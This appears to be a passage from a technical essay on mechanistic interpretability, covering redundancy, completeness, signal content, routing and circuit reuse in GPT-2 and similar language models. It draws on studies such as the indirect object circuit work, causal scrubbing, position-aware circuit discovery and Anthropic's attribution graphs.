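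Some of the compensation may also come from connections that are active all the time. Several of the Backup Name Movers already had small positive effects before the ablation. Rushing and Nanda note that earlier work explained part of the backup behaviour as a by-product of copy suppression, in which a head lowers the score of a word the model is already about to repeat. On that explanation, a head such as 10.7 suppresses the Name Movers' prediction on every prompt, and suppresses it less when they are ablated because the prediction is weaker.

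Opposition of this kind is widespread in some newer models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream on about 100,000 tokens of ordinary text, without ablating anything. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. In five of seven model families, adjacent layers averaged about −0.2, while layers further apart mostly scored zero or above. In Llama 3.1 8B, the typical token went through 8 to 11 such reversals. The pattern was absent early in training and strengthened later, so it is learned. Interventions also showed that a layer corrects more when the layer before it contributes more.

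In such a model, ablating a layer would also remove much of the next layer's correction. The net loss would be smaller than the layer's direct effect, so the researcher would measure self-repair even though no backup had become active. This can't explain the Backup Name Movers, because GPT-2 is one of the two families without the pattern. But it shows that compensation after an ablation can come from a connection the model uses constantly.

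Mechanists face a similar problem in biology. Craver and colleagues discuss the two kidneys, either of which can compensate for the loss of the other. But compensation in an animal can also change the parts. After the loss of one kidney, the other grows over the following weeks, so an experimenter who waits is studying an altered mechanism. In contrast, self-repair in a language model happens within a single run and doesn't change the weights.

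A hospital's emergency generator is a closer comparison for the Backup Name Movers than a pair of kidneys, since both kidneys work all the time. The generator is part of the mechanism that keeps the wards lit during a power cut, but not of the one that lights them on an ordinary day. A backup head that is idle on ordinary prompts similarly belongs in an explanation of how the model keeps working after damage, but not obviously in an explanation of how it normally finds "Mary". McGrath and colleagues raise the same question about which component is responsible for an output, and suggest that philosophical work on actual causation may help. Philosophers call such cases preemption. One cause produces the effect, but another would have produced it otherwise, so the effect doesn't depend on the cause that produced it.

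### Completeness

A circuit can leave out a redundant part and still score perfectly for faithfulness. Wang and colleagues introduced a further criterion, completeness, to catch this. Let F be the average logit difference, M the full model, C the circuit, and K any set of the circuit's components. The incompleteness score is

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

and it should be small for every choice of K. In the OR example, a circuit containing only edge a is perfectly faithful. If K contains a, however, the circuit outputs 0 and the full model still outputs 1, so the score is 1.

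The 26 heads of the indirect object circuit have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues sampled them in three ways. They first removed ten random sets, then each class of heads as a whole, and the incompleteness scores were all small. Finally, they built up K one head at a time, each time drawing ten of the remaining heads at random and removing the one that most increased the score. (Their pseudocode uses a slightly different rule, picking the head with the greatest effect on the circuit alone.) This greedy search found sets for which the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference.

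The greedy search looks for the worst case, so 3.09 is not a typical error. It still shows that the model has ways of doing the task, or of failing at it, that the circuit lacks. The sets are hard to interpret. One combines two Name Movers, two Induction Heads and a Previous Token Head, and Wang and colleagues did not work out what compensates for what. Since they removed whole heads, the result doesn't show whether the circuit is missing components or connections.

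The smaller 13-head version of the circuit did clearly worse on the random and class-wise removals. Both circuits had similarly high scores under the greedy search.

Some later researchers replaced this criterion with one that needs less computation: they remove the circuit from the model and check that the model can no longer do the task. This test catches the missing OR edge, since the model still works after losing only a. But a circuit that contains only one of an AND node's two edges would pass, because removing either edge is enough to stop the output.

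### Sorting edges by how they combine

Chen and colleagues classify edges in trained models by comparing the two directions of patching. They search for one circuit by putting contrast signals into the clean run, and for a second by putting clean signals into the contrast run. An edge that appears only in the first circuit counts as AND, one that appears only in the second counts as OR, and one that appears in both counts as additive.

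The classification was tested on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small by removing one or two edges of the same type from a receiver, 30 times for each receiver. Removing two AND edges did about as much damage as removing one. Removing two additive edges did much more damage than removing one. Removing a single OR edge had little effect, but this result was almost guaranteed, since an edge counts as OR only if the clean-run search discarded it. The comparisons between removing one and two edges are therefore better evidence for the classification.

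The classified edges fit the known circuit. The AND edges into a receiver usually come from heads with different roles. For example, the Induction Heads depend on signals from both Duplicate Token and Previous Token Heads. The OR edges nearly always come from heads with the same role, such as several Induction Heads that all send to one S-Inhibition Head. The three Name Movers appear as additive inputs to the logits, which seems at odds with the 5% loss when Wang and colleagues removed all three. Probably the Name Movers' outputs do add up at the logits, but other heads compensate when the Name Movers are removed.

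Chen and colleagues acknowledge that when the search is ACDC, the method mislabels one edge of an OR pair. ACDC keeps that edge in the clean-run search, so it appears in both circuits and counts as additive. Only the other edge gets the right label. The proportions of the three edge types also depend on the search method. ACDC found nearly equal numbers of each, while the other two methods found far fewer OR edges. The counts are therefore not a reliable measure of how much redundancy the model contains.

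Combining the two directions made the circuits more complete. Across three tasks and six circuit sizes from 100 to 5,000 edges, removing a combined circuit did more damage than removing an ordinary one of equal size. Repeated searches also produced more similar circuits. With 5,000 edges on the indirect object task, two ordinary circuits differed on average by 127 more edges than two combined ones when ACDC was used, and by about 510 more with the mask method. For two of the three search methods, faithfulness was about the same, so a researcher who measured only faithfulness would often have seen no reason to prefer the combined circuits.

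Even testing each edge in both directions fails to detect a majority vote. Suppose that three edges each carry 1 on the clean input and 0 on the contrast input, and the receiver outputs 1 if at least two of them carry 1. Replacing any one edge in the clean run doesn't change the output, because the other two still carry 1. Restoring any one edge in the contrast run doesn't change it either, because the other two still carry 0.

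Any two of the edges are also enough to reproduce the whole behaviour, so each of the three hypotheses that list two edges would explain 100% of the effect by the measure of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. Removing the two listed edges from the model stops the output, so the circuit also passes the completeness test that takes less computation. Wang and colleagues' original criterion does detect the missing edge. If K contains one of the two listed edges, removing K leaves the circuit with one vote and an output of 0, while the model still has two votes and outputs 1.

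### Competing mechanisms

Components can also work against each other. *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) studied this in seven language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The models had to close one to four brackets at the end of a line of code, using a single token for each number of closing brackets. Every model was always right with one or two brackets, but all four GPT-2 models were always wrong with four.

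For each attention head and MLP neuron, Rai and colleagues checked which of the four tokens its own output favoured most. In CodeLlama-7b, 27 of the 1,024 heads reached at least 70% accuracy for only one number of brackets, six did so for two, and one, head 30.0, did so for all four. Head 30.0 was right almost every time, while the full model was right 96% of the time. Most components raised the scores of right and wrong tokens together, and the model's answer came from adding up many such contributions.

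Rai and colleagues infer that the models fail because unreliable components outweigh reliable ones, not because they lack reliable ones. To test this, they ranked the components by reliability and multiplied the outputs of the most reliable by a factor between 1.1 and 2. Accuracy on the bracket task rose from 0% to around 100% in some models, and accuracy on arithmetic problems rose by up to about 20 percentage points. The right signal must already have been present for amplification to work so well.

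Rai and colleagues call the reliable and unreliable parts separate mechanisms, but they examined only the components that write directly to the logits. Two heads that promote different answers might depend on the same earlier heads, in which case one mechanism would be sending conflicting signals. Path patching each head's inputs would help settle this, and would also show the heads' opposing effects, as it did for the Name Movers and Negative Name Movers.

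### The cost of testing combinations

Testing edges in both directions only about doubles the number of experiments, but testing combinations of edges requires far more. A set of n edges contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples. The 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small form about 528 million pairs and 5.7 trillion triples, and the number of possible sets of edges has 9,781 digits. At a thousand runs a second, testing every pair on one prompt would take six days, and testing every triple would take about 180 years.

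Researchers can run fewer tests by combining only the edges that a circuit search has kept. For example, ACDC's 68-edge circuit for the Greater-Than task has only 2,278 pairs of edges and 50,116 triples. But the search may already have discarded one edge of each redundant pair, so these tests can miss the relations of most interest.

Another option is to test only pairs of edges that enter the same input of the same component. GPT-2 small has about 1.6 million such pairs, or about one in every 325 possible pairs. This would cover the OR and AND nodes above, but not the dependence between a head's query and its key, which are separate inputs. It would also miss redundancy between two routes that join only several layers later.

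Group interventions take the least compute. The seven classes of heads in the indirect object circuit allow only 128 combinations, which a researcher could test in minutes. But the groups have to match how the model's parts substitute for one another. Wang and colleagues list four damaging sets from their greedy search. Each mixes heads from at least three classes and leaves out other members of those classes, so removing whole classes would not have produced any of them.

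## What an edge does not show: signal content, routing, timing and grouping

Path patching established that the S-Inhibition Heads of GPT-2 small act on the queries of the Name Movers, but it did not show what information the S-Inhibition Heads send. They might send the name to avoid ("John") or the place to avoid (where "John" first appears). Patching from a prompt with three unrelated names destroys both kinds of information, so the logit difference falls whichever kind the heads send. The edge between the two classes also does not show which words exchange information on a particular prompt, or whether the four S-Inhibition Heads act as a unit.

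### What the S-Inhibition Heads send

Wang and colleagues separated the two possibilities with contrast prompts that changed one kind of information and kept the other. They took sentences like the one about Mary and John, in which "John" is the repeated name, and made three alterations:

- Replace the names with random ones in the same pattern. The repeated name keeps its place but is no longer "John".
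- Swap the first two names. "John" is still the repeated name, but its first mention is now where "Mary" was.
- Make "Mary" the subject of the last clause. This reverses both the repeated name and its place.

Combining these gave six sets of prompts. Wang and colleagues ran the model on the original sentences and substituted the outputs that the four S-Inhibition Heads gave on each set. They call the information about the name the token signal, T, and the information about its place the position signal, P. P is 1 when the signal is the original one and −1 when it is reversed. T takes the same values, and 0 when the names are random. A simple sum fits the results well:

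logit difference ≈ 2.31 P + 0.99 T

| Position signal | Token signal | Measured logit difference | Value from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 3.55 | 3.30 |
| Original | Random | 2.45 | 2.31 |
| Original | Reversed | 1.77 | 1.32 |
| Reversed | Original | −0.99 | −1.32 |
| Reversed | Random | −1.96 | −2.31 |
| Reversed | Reversed | −3.16 | −3.30 |

Reversing the position signal is enough to make the model rank "John" above "Mary", even when the token signal still correctly marks "John" as the name to avoid. Wang and colleagues report a mean error for the formula of 7% of the original logit difference. All six measured values are higher than the formula's predictions, by 0.28 on average, and adding that constant would reduce the error to about 3%. Some other route may give "Mary" a small advantage regardless of what these heads send.

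Wang and colleagues used ordinary activation patching here, so the altered outputs reached every later component, not only the Name Movers' queries. The numbers therefore measure the total effect of changing the S-Inhibition Heads' outputs, although the Name Movers did shift their attention to "John" when both signals were reversed.

The same method showed where the position signal comes from. Replacing the outputs of the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads with their outputs from prompts that had a different position signal lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-Inhibition Heads did. Using their outputs from prompts with different names in the same places had less than 8% of that effect. These heads therefore supply the position signal and almost none of the token signal.

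A "position" signal could still encode several things. Lengthening the start of the sentence, which moves both mentions of "John" by the same amount, changed the logit difference only from 3.56 to 3.57. This rules out a signal about absolute position. Wang and colleagues expect that the signal mostly encodes the distance between the two mentions, but it could also encode which of the two names came first. Varying the distance while keeping the order would help distinguish these possibilities.

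### Writing a message into the channel

*Talking Heads*, by Merullo and colleagues, found evidence that the signal carries the order of the names. They had already used the model's weights to find, for each S-Inhibition Head, a single direction in the residual stream through which it mainly affects Name Mover 9.9. They then replaced a head's whole output with a vector along its direction and varied the vector's length and sign. For head 8.10, a vector with one sign made 9.9 avoid whichever name came first, and a vector with the opposite sign made it avoid whichever came second. This happened whether the repeated name came first or second.

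The vector came from the weights, so it contained no information about the names in the sentence. The experiment therefore shows that head 9.9 can respond to position without a token signal, which the earlier substitutions could only suggest. Random heads and other directions did not have the same effect.

Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues have argued that interventions along a chosen direction can produce a "subspace illusion", where the effect is not what it appears to be. Merullo and colleagues' patching reduced the logit difference by 97.5%. They compared this with two figures from Makelov's study, −8% for a baseline direction and 111.5% for a direction optimized for the purpose. The comparison shows that the directions Merullo's group used have a strong effect, but it is more reassuring that the group chose them from the weights, without searching for whatever changed the output most.

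Knowing what a connection carries can also explain when it fails. Merullo and colleagues gave the model a list of objects, then the same list shuffled with one object missing, and asked for the missing one. They set the outputs of three S-Inhibition directions to every combination of values on a grid and recorded which object head 9.9 attended to. Each object had its own region of this three-dimensional space. With nine or ten objects, the regions became small and began to break up, and the model also did badly on long lists. Setting the three values to suit the correct object raised accuracy from 64% to 86% for three objects. For eight objects, accuracy rose to about 51%, roughly what the unaltered model achieves with four. An edge diagram would not predict the difference in accuracy between short and long lists, because the connection is present for both.

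### Causal scrubbing

These experiments tested one connection's content at a time. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* describes how to include claims about content when testing a whole circuit. In the path patching of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, a hypothesis lists the paths that matter, and those paths always carry the clean input. In causal scrubbing, the hypothesis also includes what each component on those paths represents. The test can then replace even an important component's output, as long as the replacement comes from an input with the same value of the hypothesized variable.

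Redwood Research illustrates this with a model that receives three numbers and is supposed to check whether either of the first two exceeds 3. Under the hypothesis, component A represents whether the first number exceeds 3. On the input (5, 6, 7), the test may replace A's output with its output on (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 both exceed 3. If later components use the number itself, the result will change, which counts as evidence against the hypothesis. Under the hypothesis, A also ignores the other two numbers, so the test draws those from a random input.

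The full procedure works backwards from the output. For each important input to a component, it picks a random replacement that the hypothesis allows, then does the same for the components that feed into that one. All the unimportant inputs to one component come from the same random example. The procedure repeats this many times and compares the average performance with the untouched model's.

In the table of S-Inhibition results, replacing these heads' outputs with their outputs from a prompt with other names in the same pattern lowers the logit difference from 3.55 to 2.45. If the heads sent only the position signal, this replacement should not change the logit difference, so a claim that mentions only position leaves about 31% of it unexplained.

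Causal scrubbing is better at exposing claims that are too coarse than claims that are too fine. The hypothesis that A represents the exact first number permits replacements only from inputs with the same first number, so it passes even if later components use only whether the number exceeds 3. The method also can't distinguish two variables that sort the inputs into the same groups, such as "the repeated name came first" and "the other name came second". Redwood Research acknowledges that testing the grouping is weaker than testing what the activation represents, and that some wrong hypotheses will pass.

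Researchers can also use replacements to discover what a signal carries without guessing first. In a post from Conjecture, an AI safety company, the researcher took about 100 prompts and tried every pair, giving one component its output from the second prompt while the rest of the model processed the first. The researcher grouped prompts whose signals could replace each other with little effect on the model's output, then looked for what the prompts in each group had in common. The groups matched the indirect object for the output of Name Mover 9.9, and the order of the names for its queries. For S-Inhibition Head 8.6, they mainly matched the order of the names and secondarily the repeated name, which agrees with the relative strengths of the position and token signals.

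The method also showed that head 9.7 of GPT-2 small, one of the weaker Backup Name Movers, grouped the prompts by the subject's gender, which the task doesn't require and no one had thought to test. But these groups reflect only what affects the output, which may be less than what the component contains. In the post's counterexample, a component stores the sum of two numbers, but the program outputs only whether the sum is odd or even, so stored values of 4 and 6 would look identical. The post also notes that a component may send different information along different paths. Combining the method with path patching should then give a clearer answer than replacing the component's whole output.

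### Which position feeds which

An edge from head 3.0 to the values of head 7.9 does not show which positions in the prompt exchange information. Those positions depend on the attention pattern, which the model computes separately for each prompt. Wang and colleagues added positions to their diagram by hand, while most automatic searches give each edge a single score for the whole prompt.

Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, identify two errors caused by adding up an edge's effects across positions. If an edge has an effect of 3 at one position and −3 at another, its total is zero and the search discards it. An edge with a tiny effect at every position can also outrank one with a large effect at a single position. They measured both errors on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small by comparing the top 1% of edges under different ways of combining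 scores. Allowing effects to cancel changed 17.1% of the list. Adding up effects over all positions, instead of taking the largest, changed 17.5%. By comparison, repeating the same method on different prompts changed less than 4%.

Their remedy is to give each edge a separate copy at each position and to add edges that run between positions inside an attention head. On a prompt of 15 tokens, a head has 120 pairs of positions where the first can send information to the second. Separate edges for query, key and value bring this to 360 edges per head. The whole graph for GPT-2 small grows from 32,491 edges to roughly 540,000.

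To score an edge inside a head, Haklay and colleagues replace one query, key or value at one position and recompute the head's output exactly, including the softmax. They then use a gradient, as edge attribution patching does, to estimate how much the change in output affects the final measure.

When prompts differ in length, tokens at the same position may be unrelated, so Haklay and colleagues divide each prompt into labelled spans and add together the scores of all edges between two spans. In prompts about how long an event lasted, for example, "war" and "Black Plague" both fall into the subject span. A language model can propose the spans. Given only the text, it put all four digits of a starting year into one span. After the researchers marked the tokens that most affected the model under study, it separated the first two digits from the last two, as a human had done.

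The resulting circuits matched the full model's answer at much smaller sizes than circuits without positions, in both GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B. On the Greater-Than task, they needed orders of magnitude fewer edges for similar faithfulness.

However, the graph is still an average over prompts, and the spans must come in the same order in every prompt. In the indirect object task, either name can come first. If the spans are "subject" and "indirect object", the two orders need separate graphs. If the spans are "first name" and "second name", a single graph works, but the Name Movers copy from the first span on half the prompts and from the second on the other half. Averaging then hides the choice between names, which is the circuit's main function. A positional graph shows where information went but not what determined its route.

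Researchers can test one part of a route by blocking attention between two positions. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) did this in GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers of 16 heads. Each prompt in its Colored Objects task describes three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. Path patching suggested that a few heads in layers 11 to 13, the Content Gatherers, pass information to later heads about which object the question is about. Blocking these heads' attention from the final position to the question's key words reduced accuracy from 49.6% to 35%, close to a random choice among three colours. Blocking the same attention in randomly chosen heads from those layers left accuracy at 49.9%. Blocking only attention to the word "color" did not reduce accuracy,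 although the Content Gatherers attend to it strongly, so the object's name is the part of the question that matters.

### Attribution graphs

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic took a different approach to routing with attribution graphs, drawing a separate graph for each prompt. The nodes are learned features, patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognizable concept. The researchers train a second network, called a transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the MLP layers from a small number of active features. They then substitute it for those layers and draw the graph for the substitute model. Extra "error" nodes hold whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce on the prompt, and these nodes have no interpretation.

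The graph keeps the attention weights and normalization scales fixed at their values from the original run. Each feature's input is then a sum of contributions from earlier features, and an edge's weight is the size of one contribution. But with the attention weights fixed, the graph cannot explain why attention routed information as it did.

Suppose that a head attends with weight 0.9 to "Mary" and 0.1 to "John", and that per unit of attention, copying "Mary" adds 1 to the logit difference and copying "John" subtracts 1. The head contributes 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Suppose also that an earlier feature acts only on the head's query, and that without it the head would attend equally to both names. Removing this feature from the real model reduces the head's contribution to zero. With the attention weights fixed, the contribution stays at 0.8, so the graph has no edge for this effect. An attribution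 graph of the indirect object task would therefore omit the effect of the S-Inhibition Heads on the Name Movers, which occurs through the queries.

Later in 2025, Anthropic researchers extended the method to attention scores. A score is the product of a query and a key. Each of these is a sum of contributions from features, so the score is a sum with one term for each pair of features. If 50 features are active at each of two positions, there are 2,500 terms, and a few large ones may explain why the head attends from one position to the other. The explanation must also account for the softmax, since a higher score at one position lowers the attention paid to the others.

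The edges of an attribution graph also belong to the substitute model, which may compute the same output differently from the original model. The error nodes make the two models agree on the given prompt, but they don't ensure that the models react the same way to a change. To check this, researchers suppress or strengthen a feature in the original model and see whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. Since such a change normally reaches every later component, a successful prediction supports the graph around that feature more than it supports any single edge. Patching the connection between the corresponding parts of the original model would be a more specific test.

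### Order and feedback

Within a single forward pass, connections only run forward, so claims about order need no experiment. Two heads in the same layer can't affect each other. The rate and duration of activities matter a great deal in a neuron but have no counterpart in a forward pass, because a slower computer gives the same logits.

Loops appear when the model generates text. It adds each new token to its input, so a result from the last layer can influence the first layer on the next pass. Later positions can also read intermediate results from earlier positions, but a head in layer 9 reads only what lower layers produced there, so only the new token can carry information back to a lower layer. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so each new token can carry at most about 15.6 bits back to the first layer.

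This makes the loop unusually easy to interrupt. A researcher can change a generated token, let the model continue, and see how the rest of the text changes. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They cut the reasoning short or inserted a mistake, then measured how often the final answer changed. The effect varied widely between tasks, so the written steps were part of the mechanism that produced the answer in some cases, but in others the model would mostly have given the same answer without them.

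Editing the text is a node intervention, since every later component reads the edited version. It shows that the answer depends on what the model wrote, but not which heads use it or in what order they draw on earlier steps. An edge-level version would unroll the loop into a longer graph, with one copy of the model for each new token, and feed the edited token only to chosen heads at chosen later positions. The steps would be the same as in ordinary path patching, but every token would add more edges. *Circuit Component Reuse* and the indirect object study examine only the next token, so their circuits contain no feedback of this kind.

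### Treating several heads as one part

Sorting the heads of the indirect object circuit into seven classes makes a higher-level claim than the edges do. Calling four heads "the S-Inhibition Heads" suggests that one description covers what they do together. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) offers a general theory of when an intelligible algorithm is a faithful simplification of a network's details. The basic idea is that interventions at the two levels should have matching effects. If a high-level account contains one variable for "place to avoid", changing the heads that carry it should have the effect the account predicts from changing the variable.

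The six-dataset experiment approximately meets this standard for the four heads together. It doesn't show that the heads are interchangeable, since the researchers always changed all four. A stricter test would reverse the position signal in only two of the heads, then repeat the test with the other two. If only the combined signal matters, both versions should give about the same result after the researcher adjusts for the heads' different strengths.

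The Conjecture post groups heads by signal content, linking components that sort the prompts in similar ways. In GPT-2 small and three models with 1.5 to 2.8 billion parameters, one group of heads distinguished the prompts by the indirect object, and other groups by the order of the names or by the subject's name or gender. The resulting maps of the four models looked similar, although many components in the two largest models didn't match any of the eight features the researcher tried. Heads that carry the same information may still send it to different places, so this grouping complements one based on edges.

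### Making one circuit work like another

The case for treating a group of heads as one part of a mechanism is stronger if the group does the same job in other tasks. To look for this, Merullo and colleagues used path patching to map GPT-2 Medium's circuits for the indirect object and Colored Objects tasks. In both, early heads detect a repeated word and mover heads copy the answer from the prompt. The circuits differ mainly in the middle, where inhibition heads steer the movers away from the wrong name in the indirect object task, and Content Gatherers steer them toward the right object in Colored Objects.

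Merullo and colleagues selected the most important 2% of heads at each step. This gave 32 heads across the two circuits, of which 25 appeared in both, hence the reported 78% overlap. A large overlap is not inevitable, since the Colored Objects circuit shares only 4 of the 18 components they found for the Greater-Than task. The 78% is a share of the two circuits combined, whereas 4 of 18 is a share of one circuit. Measured against either circuit alone, the 25 heads come to 86% or 89%. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that there is no settled rule for deciding which components belong to a circuit. Their overlap figure also counts nodes, and two circuits can share most of their heads but connect them differently.

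Merullo and colleagues also tested the connections from the three inhibition heads to the mover heads. The inhibition heads have no useful role in Colored Objects, and patching these connections improved the result slightly, by 1 to 3%, so an edge search would have left them out. But the heads were active, and they spread their attention over all three colours and the answer to an example question earlier in the prompt. Merullo and colleagues guessed that the connections still worked but carried a useless signal.

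If so, giving the heads a useful signal should make the movers behave as they do with indirect objects. The researchers forced the three inhibition heads to divide their attention equally between the two wrong colours. They did the same with a fourth head, the negative mover 19.1, which lowers the score of whatever it attends to.

| Heads forced to attend to the wrong colours | Accuracy |
|---|---|
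| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover only | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads only | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The intervention caused no new mistakes. The movers paid 8.7% less attention to the wrong colours on average and 2.7% more to the right one, and their direct contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. The negative mover can't have caused these changes, because none of the main movers, which are in layers 15 to 19, comes after it.

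The rise in accuracy alone would be weak evidence that the two tasks share a circuit. The researchers used the right answer to decide where the heads should attend, so any head that lowers the score of whatever it attends to would help, even if the circuits were different. This probably explains most of the negative mover's effect. One of the inhibition heads, 12.3, also lowers scores directly, though Merullo and colleagues found this effect too small to explain the improvement. The change in the movers' attention is much better evidence, because we would expect it if the tasks share the indirect object circuit, and a direct effect on the logits would not produce it.

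Path patching could complete the test. The researcher would keep the inhibition heads' attention forced but return the movers' queries to the values they had before. If the extra accuracy from the inhibition heads then disappeared, it must have depended on the connection the two tasks are supposed to share.

### How close this comes to Wimsatt's test

On Wimsatt's criterion, a property that survives rearranging the parts doesn't depend on their organization. Applying this test literally to a transformer tells us little. Swapping two heads in the same layer, along with their weights, changes nothing, because the residual stream adds up their outputs in any order. The model's behaviour isn't thereby shown to be a mere sum, like the mass of a sandpile, because the arrangement lies in what each head reads and writes. To test whether the behaviour depends on organization, an experimenter has to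 change what the heads read and write.

The Colored Objects experiment leaves every head in place and changes what four of them read. It also goes further than Wimsatt's criterion, since the researchers predicted what the new arrangement would do. Researchers usually predict that an ablation will make performance worse, and many wrong diagrams would lead to the same prediction. Here, the researchers used the diagram for one task to predict that a particular change would improve performance on another, and that certain later heads would shift their attention in a certain direction.

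The Conjecture post describes another test by predicted change, called a targeted rewrite. The researcher gave the heads that seemed to copy the indirect object signals from other prompts, so that each would copy a different, chosen name. As more heads were altered, the original name became less likely and the chosen one more likely. In the large models, however, the chosen name never became nearly as likely as the original had been, even with more than 10% of the heads altered. The account therefore predicts the direction of the change correctly but leaves out part of what determines the answer.

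The evidence for reuse is also weaker in larger models. Merullo and colleagues compared the ten heads with the largest direct effects on the logits for each task. The two tasks shared five of these heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. But four of the top ten XL heads for the indirect object task still acted as movers on Colored Objects. A larger model may have several groups of heads that can do the same job, so the same high-level description could hold for two tasks that rely on different heads.

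It is unclear why GPT-2 Medium doesn't use its inhibition heads on Colored Objects without intervention, but Merullo and colleagues suspect timing. The inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13, and the Content Gatherers are in layers 11 to 13, so the information about which object the question is about may not be complete when the inhibition heads run. A researcher could test this by running the model once, storing the Content Gatherers' outputs, and adding them to the inhibition heads' inputs on a second run. If the heads then attended to the wrong colours without being forced to, the order of the layers would be the likely cause. If they didn't, they probably can't use the information no matter when it arrives.
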